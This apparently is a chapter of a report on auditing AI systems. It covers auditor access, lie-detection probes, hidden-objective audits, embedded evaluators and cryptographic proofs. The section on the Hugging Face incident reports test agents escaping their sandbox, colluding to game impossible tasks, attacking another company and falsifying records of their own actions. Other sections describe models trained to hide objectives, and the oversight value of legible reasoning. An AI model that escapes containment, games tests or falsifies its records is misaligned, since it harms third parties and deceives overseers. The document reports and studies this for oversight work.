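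This is a good objection to relying on lists, but not to publishing them. Those people might discover that they are missing by reading a list of domains. Orr's criticism also applies less to the EU's confidential file than to its public summary. Under Annex XI, the file must describe the main design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, and how the developer selected its data. Developers would probably never be candid about this if competitors could read it, but they may be with an official who has a duty of secrecy.

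Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to measure openness. Researchers check 100 yes-or-no indicators for each company's flagship model, such as whether the company discloses how it acquired its data, and award a point for each indicator met. Companies can submit information, and the researchers look for public documents from those that do not. The December 2025 edition scored 13 companies. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Training data remained one of the subjects companies disclosed least about.

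Some of the fall may be due to the researchers changing indicators and adding companies, rather than to greater secrecy. Companies also earn a point for a disclosure whether or not anyone finds it useful, so a company could score well with an unsafe model. This edition cannot show what the new laws achieved, because AB 2013 took effect weeks later and the Commission's powers the following August. It does show that voluntary disclosure left large differences between companies. IBM's 95 is also good evidence that some companies could disclose much more and stay in business, though IBM sells mainly to other businesses and may have less to lose from openness than a company whose main product is a chatbot.

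### Trusting the regulator

The main objection to confidential filing, which also applies to the EU court's credit-score procedure, is that outsiders have to trust the official who reads the file. Under the AI Act, the official may never ask for the file, in which case it is of no use to outsiders, and they would not know. A regulator's priorities can also change. American bank supervisors withdrew their detailed advice on vendor models in 2026, the health department repealed its disclosure requirements for hospital tools, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. If a summary is published on a website, the copies people have already made stay available after a change of policy.

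Officials also tend to look for problems they already know about. Hattingh compares training data to an ingredient found to be toxic only after years of use. If the ingredient list is public, anyone who learns of the danger can check which products contain the ingredient, without first having to persuade a regulator to look.

Readers still have to trust OpenAI's published summary, because they cannot check it against the data and a false summary would look much like an honest one. Developers also have more reason to be vague when rivals and copyright lawyers can read what they write, so much of what the EU keeps in confidential files would probably not appear in a public document.

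The public could have more reason to trust the Commission if it reported regularly on its work. Without revealing anyone's data sources, it could publish how many developers' files it had requested, which models it had tested, what faults it had found and why it had closed a case. It could also let outside experts compare a sample of public summaries with the confidential files and publish how many were misleading. The public would still not see the files, but could tell whether anyone was using them. Evaluators inside AI companies have a similar problem, because they also see material they cannot publish.

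## An experiment on how much access an audit needs

Auditors often ask to see a model's internals, but vendors would rather let them query the model. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published an experiment that measured how much access to the internals helps, and whether an auditor without it can do as well with more queries or more computing power.

### The argument over internals

Casper and colleagues' case for deeper access is strongest for rare failures. A limited number of queries can prove that a failure exists but not that there are none. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which change to an input would do most to produce a harmful output, instead of guessing. The auditor can also retrain the model on a few examples to see whether a dangerous ability the vendor suppressed comes back.

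A model's internals can sometimes provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what each wants to hear. Black-box tests can only collect examples of its answers. If a classifier could not predict from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence that the model doesn't pander.

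A few weeks later, mathbabe, who audits algorithms for companies and regulators, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) that an audit should decide whether a system harms people, not why. Engineers can look for the cause, and an auditor also paid to fix problems would have a conflict of interest. mathbabe also denied that black-box auditors have to invent their inputs. They use all the historical records they can get, which show how the system treated real people.

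This is persuasive for credit scores and insurance denials, where many past decisions show the harm. But a language model that nobody has used yet has no records. Records are also little help against a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off only by a secret trigger, because the trigger may never have come up. *AI Integrity* (2026), a policy report on backdoors, recommends white-box tests and checks of the training data for this reason. The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of audit, so it makes sense to measure the value of access separately for each.

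### How the experiment works

Goyal and colleagues used a small neural network, called a probe, to play the auditor. The probe receives whatever the auditor is allowed to see of a model and gives a verdict, such as whether a reply is a lie. The researchers trained it on cases with known answers, tested it on new ones, and repeated this with different amounts of three resources:

- Access starts with the model's output, then adds its raw score or word probabilities, then its hidden layers, beginning near the output.
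- Data is the number of queries.
- Compute is the number of adjustable weights in the probe.

| | Fairness gaps | Falsified answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the vendor report the model's answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
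| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
| Weights in the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Measure of success | Average error of the estimate | AUROC | AUROC |

They then drew level curves, which connect combinations of resources that produce equally good audits. If one curve runs from "many queries, little access" to "few queries, much access", an auditor can make up for limited access with more queries. If adding a resource never moves the auditor to a better curve, the auditor has no reason to ask for it. A better-designed probe might do more with the same resources, so the results show the least that an auditor could achieve.

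### Fairness gaps

If a model approves 50% of men and 40% of women, its fairness gap is 0.10. With the larger probes, more queries reduced the average error in estimating this gap by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, but access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

The reason is that the gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the necessary information. The auditor's main problem is having too few of them. With 50 men and 50 women, the standard error of the estimated gap is

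√(0.50 × 0.50 / 50 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 50) ≈ 0.10

which is as large as the gap itself. With 5,000 of each it falls to 0.01. Seeing how the model processed the first 100 applicants would tell the auditor little about the others.

A person suing for discrimination may have to show more than a difference in a tool's results between groups. Under US employment law, if the employer shows that the tool serves a business need, the person suing must show that a less discriminatory alternative would have worked about as well. The obvious way to show this is to train an alternative, but few claimants can afford to, and vendors claim trade secrecy over the model and its data.

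*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cheaper method. The claimant trains as few as seven small models and uses them to estimate a curve showing the best performance possible at each size of fairness gap. A formula then extends the curve to models as large as the disputed one. If the disputed model is far from the curve, a fairer model with similar performance probably exists. The defendant has to provide a small sample of the training data and estimates of the model's size and how much data it was trained on, but not the model itself. Cen and colleagues have tested the formula only on synthetic data, so a court might reasonably want to see it work on data from real applicants first.

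### Falsified answers

In the second task, the probe had to detect whether the vendor had secretly substituted a different input. For example, an auditor might submit a woman's loan application, and the vendor might run a similar man's application through the model and return that result instead. The researchers chose each substitute to be as similar as possible to the original input while receiving the opposite decision with about the same confidence.

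Probes given only the decision had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of their size or the number of queries. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The last gain makes sense because that layer is most likely to retain traces of the application the vendor actually used. Using more than about 100 queries per model made little difference.

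Access to the model's internals was decisive, but it did not make detection easy. The average AUROC with that access was about 0.69, although this average includes probes that had only one query per model to learn from. The access needed also depended on how carefully the vendor cheated. When the researchers stopped matching the model's confidence, the substitutes tended to be borderline cases with raw scores near zero, and an auditor could detect them almost perfectly from the raw score alone.

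A black-box auditor may do better in practice than the 0.50 suggests. The probe evaluated each answer separately, whereas an auditor could submit several nearly identical applications and look for contradictions. This would work only if the vendor falsified some answers and not others. But a vendor could also falsify the internals. Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than changing a decision, but they did not test it, since their probes were always given genuine activations for the substitute. A cryptographic proof, covered in a later case, could show that an answer came from the stated model without revealing the internals.

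The result also shows a weakness in audits based on historical records. If the company altered the records before supplying them, the decisions alone may not reveal the changes.

### Lies

For the third task, the researchers used conversations from Liars' Bench, a public dataset. An instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user then asks whether a statement is true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instruction. The table gives the largest probe's AUROC, averaged over the four language models.

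| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| The same and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| The same and six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer, the probe scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it scored with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. The 0.90 required word probabilities, which count as grey-box access, so the black-box score is 0.86. The best audits needed both data and access, but access to five more hidden layers added little. Computing power mattered even less. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger gained at most 0.035, and logistic regression, a simple statistical method, did about as well as the neural networks.

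These averages combine models with different results. On Qwen, 100 transcripts with a hidden layer gave 0.98 and 3,000 without one gave 0.88, so the extra transcripts did not make up for the missing access. On Mistral, the 3,000 transcripts did slightly better, with 0.88 against 0.85. A rule based on the Qwen result might therefore require access to internals that an auditor of Mistral could do without.

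The experiment may also underestimate the value of data. The 3,000 transcripts for each model covered only about 300 statements, each posed several times, so a more varied collection might have narrowed the gap.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. In these tests, a model denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question, deliberately chose a wrong option, or claimed a personality opposite to the one it usually described. With all the data and access available, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar kinds of lie to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. For deliberately wrong options, it was 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, about the level of chance.

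More access sometimes lowered a probe's score. On Llama's wrong options, a probe with text and word probabilities scored 0.57, better than one that also had the hidden layers. For probes with access to hidden layers, more training transcripts also slightly reduced the average score on unfamiliar lies. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes partly learned to recognise the effect of being told to lie. If so, they would be least useful for catching a model that lies without being told to, which is what an auditor most wants to find.

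*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar problem with probes on the same version of Llama. The probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on but failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. One probe scored about 0.28 on unfamiliar data, worse than guessing.

### Limits of the experiment

The classifiers in the fairness and falsification tasks had five inputs, 865 adjustable numbers each, and synthetic training data. A commercial credit model may have hundreds of inputs, and its internals may be harder to interpret or contain more useful information. The finding about fairness should carry over reasonably well, because a gap in outputs means the same thing in a model of any size. There is less reason to expect the same gains from each hidden layer in a large model.

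The researchers also trained the probes on data that a real auditor might lack. The fairness probe learned from 1,155 models whose gaps the researchers already knew, and the falsification probe learned from about 1,050 models with answers already labelled as honest or false. An auditor of one proprietary model would have to build similar models and hope that they resembled it closely enough.

The level curves overstate how well an ordinary audit would do, because they show the best of 64 runs, chosen by performance on the test cases. An auditor does not know in advance which run will be best. The best run is often only slightly better than the average. For a probe that read only Mistral's replies, the best run scored 0.81 and the average was 0.78. But with few transcripts and a very small probe, results on Qwen varied so much from run to run that the best one is a poor guide to what to expect.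 The lie-detection figures above are averages, so they do not have this problem.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that a company that does not want to reveal its model's internals could bargain with an auditor by offering more queries instead. No company took part in their experiment, so it measured only what the auditor would gain from such a deal. Answering queries is also risky for companies, since competitors can use the answers to copy a model. A company might rather show a trusted auditor one hidden layer than answer a million queries.

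### Hidden objectives

Auditing a model for a fault that nobody has named is harder than auditing it for lies, because the auditor does not know what to look for. In a 2025 auditing game, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in how it was graded and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues note that the team that failed to find it was limited to an interface.

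This result supports Casper's side, but the game involved only one model, and only one team had restricted access. The successful teams could also examine the training data, so the game does not show how much access to the weights contributed to their success. In a later game, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

To get broader evidence, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flattered users, and others favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained the models not to admit these behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

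The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It was a black-box tool in which a second AI model wrote many opening passages for the audited model to continue as plain text. The next two best tools were also black-box. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40% to 47% on one of the easier groups of models, but lowered it slightly on the models with the strongest training against confession. On the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than about two percentage points.

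Some black-box tools work because they take a model out of its usual role. One model praised everything that Anthropic's researchers showed it but treated other people normally. The agent rarely noticed this by talking to the model. When a tool made the model write the user's messages instead of its own, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then found the favouritism in 15 of 16 investigations of one version.

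These results count against the idea that white-box access always improves an audit, but they do not show that vendors can safely refuse it. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and often failed to use good evidence from the white-box tools. A more capable investigator might do better. The best tool worked mainly on models trained on documents describing their hidden behaviour, and this training may have made them unusually likely to repeat those descriptions. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which has an interest in how much access auditors demand, though they have released the models and tools for others to check.

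In this study, "black-box" access includes more than an ordinary customer gets. A chat window usually doesn't let people choose the first words of the model's reply or make the model write the user's side of the conversation. A vendor that offered only a chat window would withhold the tools that worked best.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It tested an auditing agent on models with planted biases, and with black-box tools the agent did better on models that mentioned their bias more often (a correlation of 0.79). A model that did not mention its bias would be harder to catch with those tools. The paper recommends judging white-box tools together with black-box ones, since an auditor who can see activations can almost certainly question the model too.

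### What an auditor could ask for

To measure a fairness gap, an auditor could ask for decisions on a large, representative sample of applicants, with each person's group recorded. If the approval rates are around 50% and 40%, measuring the gap to within three percentage points takes about

1.96² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 0.03² ≈ 2,090 people in each group

A regulator has little reason to ask for a model's weights, because the deployer may already have the necessary records. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes a typical division in which the vendor has the model's internals, the deployer has the logs and prompts, and an outside regulator sees only inputs and outputs. If the regulator can get the deployer's records, it may not need anything from the vendor.

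An auditor who suspects falsified answers should ask for more access. In the experiment, raw scores and hidden layers for about 100 queries per model provided most of the available benefit, and the layer nearest the input was useful. The auditor could also resubmit old applications and compare the answers with the decisions the deployer recorded at the time, if the vendor has not changed the model since. This requires no access to the model's internals, and a vendor would find it hard to alter records that another company holds.

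To test for lies, an auditor could reasonably request word probabilities and one hidden layer near the output, along with several hundred conversations that include many kinds of lie. The auditor should keep at least one kind of lie out of the probe's training and report the score on it separately. The vendor would not have to hand over the raw activations. Goyal and colleagues averaged each hidden layer over the words of a reply and compressed the result, from 8,192 numbers to 256 for Llama, and the probe still worked well. The vendor could do this on its own computers, but it would need to check what the compressed numbers reveal, because Casper and colleagues warn that some combinations of internal signals can help someone reconstruct the weights.

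To look for hidden objectives, the auditor should ask to see the training data, to choose the opening words of the model's replies, and to have the model continue plain text. Vendors have good reasons to be careful, because the data may be their most valuable secret and a model continuing plain text can reproduce parts of it. They may prefer to let the auditor work on their premises, under the same duty of secrecy as their staff.

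## Outside examiners inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could break into software. Hundreds of the agents escaped the test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI then let three outside researchers work at its offices and read the agents' records. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have both hosted embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company for weeks or months. These assessors see material that customers and journalists don't, but the company decides how much they see and can stop them from publishing some of it.

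### The Hugging Face incident

In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the outside findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR researchers Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra wrote it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They worked together on ways to get a passing score anyway, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the test was scored. In at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, an agent also falsified part of the record of its own actions, though the falsifications the researchers found were small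 trials.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. No customer could have tested it. Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished product could not have caught a problem that arose so early in development. That is hard to dispute for this incident, and it is the best reason to let outside examiners in before a release.

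### What three researchers could learn in six days

OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, how they worked together, and whether the nature of the test contributed. The first six resemble questions that METR had published a day before the agreement. OpenAI added the last, which is fair because the impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to cheat, but it is also the most likely of the seven to shift attention from the model to the test.

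The review did not cover three other topics on METR's list: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage and the company's plans for preventing a repeat. It covered events only up to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents continued to compromise its own systems after that. METR could therefore describe in detail what the agents did in one week, but could not explain why OpenAI had a model that would behave that way.

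The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, for two days each time, to clear up questions about the data and study a fuller set of transcripts. The extra visits changed the findings. For instance, the researchers had thought that a recurring word in the messages referred to a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

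Even if all three researchers had worked all six days, each would have had to read about 70 extremely long transcripts a day. They instead gave most of the reading to AI models, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was also one of the models in the original experiments. METR calls its AI assistants "often-unreliable" and found that their search had missed some falsified records, so the figure of 96 is a minimum.

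The researchers also couldn't query the prototype. They could read what the agents had done when a task was impossible, for example, but they couldn't give the same model a possible task to see whether it still cheated. OpenAI told them that its own staff had no access to the prototype either.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account. The researchers kept the right to describe important removals, and they state that OpenAI made none beyond those they noted. They also acknowledge that, while drafting, they worried that "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents. They say this affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions. This pressure can arise without payment or threats, because investigators who depend on invitations have to consider whether the next company will invite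 them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon made the same promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

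| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the questions | Amodei described a broad role: checking safety commitments, reporting incidents and helping to assess models and their training | OpenAI and each assessor agree on a scope, and METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
| What they can see | Internal tools and information, with access close to that of staff | What OpenAI provides for each assessment, such as unreleased models, training data and monitoring records |
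| Who pays | METR took no payment for its first assessment, but used Anthropic's models free of charge | METR's policy is to take no payment, and Transluce takes none for its pilot; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
| Who can redact or delay | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto a report | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| If the company refuses or withdraws access | METR has no legal power to get it back | Transluce can appeal to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can publish what OpenAI refused |

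The assessors at OpenAI have different jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Apollo, which has six people there for four months, will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developers, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened inside the company, and whether anyone would notice it in a model's reasoning. Apollo had published much the same list in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) six weeks before OpenAI announced the pilot, so OpenAI did not simply choose questions that suited it.

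Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation. Goodfire, which specialises in studying models' internals, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that this looks a lot like contract work. He is right to treat it separately, because although Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, customers shouldn't read its presence as an outside check.

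### How close the access is to an employee's

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to warn the assessors about a manager would probably hesitate.

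Apollo is also limited in how it can use what employees say. Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence, for example in the system's logs. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. This rule reasonably protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but readers would learn only that some information was missing, not that monitoring had been off for a week.

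OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. This is true of a first attempt, but Altman had promised employee-like access without calling it one. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Apollo has the right to describe its own working conditions, so the public would at least hear about it if that happened.

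Transluce accepted a more serious restriction, a ban on publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Suppose it finds that one of OpenAI's tests catches 90% of deceptive answers from a released model and 50% of those from an internal one. The public would see only the 90% figure, while the board's Safety and Security Committee would see both because it receives the unredacted report. The Hugging Face prototype, the model behind the incident that led to these promises, was internal, so under this rule Transluce couldn't have published findings about it.

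### METR's first findings at Anthropic

The METR evaluators were at Anthropic from August to the end of October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They began before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, and their combined hours equalled roughly two and a half full-time jobs. They conducted about fifteen staff interviews and studied internal data on computing, headcount and AI use to find out how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company whose models build better models could lose track of what it has built.

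In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to a note at the top, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

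Whether the redacted evidence is good enough depends on how far a reader trusts METR. A scientist would not accept a result whose best data were missing, but bank depositors rely on an examiner's judgement without seeing the bank's loan files. Redactions are a bigger problem when the evidence is ambiguous, and METR says much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they have no access to it.

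During the same visit, METR also saw the private version of a risk report that Anthropic had released publicly in August. The public version described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

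The difference between 1.97 and 2 is negligible as a measurement, and the public sentence was not false, but a reader would have taken "not yet" to mean a larger gap than appeared in Anthropic's own numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. California's SB 53 lets developers publish redacted safety documents without anyone comparing them with the originals. In this case, someone did compare them, without exposing any of Anthropic's secrets.

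### Written reasoning as a secret

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, in text that researchers call the chain of thought. It is unusual among model internals because it is in ordinary language, so an overseer can read it without special methods. In the Hugging Face investigation, it was the best evidence of motive. The message board recorded what the agents did, and their written reasoning showed that agents had recognised the attack as outside their tasks and had joined partly because the results might help other agents.

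The agents put much effort into falsifying records of their actions but showed no sign of trying to disguise their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning. If a company punished a model whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating, the model might learn to keep cheating without mentioning it. Apollo Research therefore wants developers to keep the reasoning legible, so that an overseer would notice a model planning to work against them.

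Vendors have reasons to keep the same text from customers. If a model shows its full reasoning, a rival can ask it 1,000 mathematics problems and train its own model on the worked solutions. The answers alone would add little to what textbooks already provide. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of seeking such reasoning by asking Claude to write out the steps behind finished answers. OpenAI cited competitive advantage in 2024 when it hid the reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model, and showed users a summary instead.

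OpenAI's other reason at the time is harder to dismiss. If customers can read a model's reasoning, the company has to worry about rude, alarming or embarrassing passages, and the obvious remedy is to train them away. That would make the text unreliable as evidence of how the model reached its answer. Hiding the reasoning from customers can therefore help overseers, as long as some overseer outside the company can read it. Otherwise, customers have to trust the company's account of what the reasoning contains. Even the full text may be an unreliable guide, since models sometimes leave out the consideration that decided their answer.

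In late 2026, a bank that pays to use a leading closed model usually gets the answer and perhaps a summary of the reasoning. The summary helps an employee follow the answer, but it may omit the step that would have revealed a mistake. Outside assessors get to see more of the reasoning than customers do. Transluce can read the raw reasoning of a handful of OpenAI models. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gave METR raw reasoning from their most capable internal models, then decided what non-public information METR could disclose.

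The Hugging Face researchers put more than 100 raw excerpts in their private report to OpenAI, but the company limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property. The researchers paraphrased some of the others. A hundred short excerpts would be almost useless for training a rival's model, so concern about copying can't fully explain the limit. OpenAI may have been protecting what the excerpts reveal about how it trained the prototype. The paraphrases kept most of the meaning, but readers need an agent's actual words to judge whether it "knew" it was doing wrong.

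### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded assessors to the supervisors who work inside large banks. In both cases, outsiders sit among the staff, see confidential files and come to know the business well enough to notice when something has changed. The legal position is very different. A bank has to open its books to its examiners, and can't choose them or end the examination because it dislikes their questions. Lying to an examiner can be a crime. If an examiner finds an unsafe practice, the examiner's agency can order the bank to stop it.

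METR can do none of this at Anthropic. It can recommend a change, publish its disagreement or leave. OpenAI has to approve each Transluce employee in advance and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible things to check, but a bank doesn't get to approve its examiners. OpenAI also decides whether Transluce gets any access beyond what the two first agreed.

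METR, Apollo and Transluce have one advantage over bank examiners, because they will publish their findings. A bank examiner's findings about a particular bank are normally confidential, so depositors rarely learn that an examiner was worried until it is too late to act. The assessors can also tell the public about redactions or refusals that limited their conclusions. Publicity is their only real sanction. It may have considerable force against a company that wants customers and legislators to trust it, but it works less well on one that has already decided to accept bad press.

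### Why the companies set limits

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It said its redactions to METR's assessment removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is partly commercial, but it can also be about safety, since a faster race leaves every company less time to find faults. Either concern could justify removing the same paragraph, so outsiders can't tell which one the company had in mind.

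Assessors can also leak secrets unintentionally. METR has disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. It believes they reached nothing sensitive in either case. A nonprofit that holds several AI companies' secrets would be an attractive target, and probably an easier one than the companies. Companies can therefore reasonably require assessors to use company computers on company premises. But this risk doesn't justify restricting which employees assessors can talk to, since the employees already know the secrets.

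### Whether invited assessors are independent

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR can afford to refuse Anthropic's money, having raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, but money isn't the only kind of tie. SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too close to the company, too small, and dependent on authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR admits to ties that might force an accountant to give up a client's audit. In a passage Gyges quotes, it says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also houses some of those employees.

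Few people understand these models well enough to examine them, and many of them know each other. A rule that excluded everyone with a friend at Anthropic might leave only examiners who couldn't tell a serious fault from a harmless one. Disclosing these friendships helps, and so would a second team with different personal ties. OpenAI does better here by using several organisations, but it gave them different subjects, so none of them will check another's conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has begun talks with others, including Hugging Face.

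Gyges's point about authority seems the more serious one. METR's findings so far don't look like those of a captured evaluator. METR told readers that most of its best evidence was missing and that Anthropic might have crossed its own threshold. But it did so while the arrangement was new and Anthropic had every reason to be seen to welcome criticism. The arrangement will be tested when an assessor finds something that could delay a valuable release. Payment matters less than authority. Banks pay fees that fund the OCC, their main federal supervisor, but the OCC can still examine them because they cannot refuse to pay or to let it in.

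### Government evaluators

Legislators could give evaluators the powers that METR and the others lack. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Like two other proposals, it would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. A company could not remove these evaluators after an unwelcome finding, and they would not need the company to invite them back.

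They would have other weaknesses. The government would have to hire people the companies can pay far more, and a new administration could tell them to examine something else. They might also keep their findings confidential, as bank examiners do. A law could reduce that problem by requiring the examiners to publish their conclusions and protecting the right of private assessors to do the same. None of the proposals has become law. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until around July 2028.

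## Cryptographic proofs: checking a model without seeing it

An embedded assessor has to see a company's secrets, and everyone else has to trust the assessor's account of them. With a zero-knowledge proof, a vendor could convince outsiders of a fact about its model without showing the model to anyone. The proof is a file that anyone can check by computer. It shows that a stated calculation on hidden numbers gave a stated result and reveals nothing else about those numbers. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) proposes such proofs for audits because vendors and users can rarely agree on an outsider they both trust.

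### A credit model, step by step

Take the lender's credit score from the Austrian case, which accepts anyone with at least 530 points:

score = 400 + 40 × monthly income in thousands of euros + 5 × years at current address − 60 × missed payments

Suppose the cut-off is public but the four numbers in the formula are secret, and an auditor wants to know whether the model approves men more often than women.

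The vendor first publishes a commitment, which fixes the formula without disclosing it. To make one, the vendor puts the four numbers and a long random number through a hash function, a procedure that turns any data into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find different numbers with the same fingerprint, so the vendor cannot change the formula later. The random number keeps outsiders from guessing the formula. Without it, if each of the four numbers were a whole number between −1,000 and 1,000, a fast computer could try all of the about 16 trillion possible formulas until one matched.

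The auditor supplies the test data, say 100 applications from men and 100 from women, only after the vendor has committed to a model. Otherwise, the vendor could commit to a model built to do well on those applications.

Next, the vendor's software writes the model's calculation as equations. For an applicant who earns €3,000 a month, has lived at the same address for four years and has missed one payment, they are:

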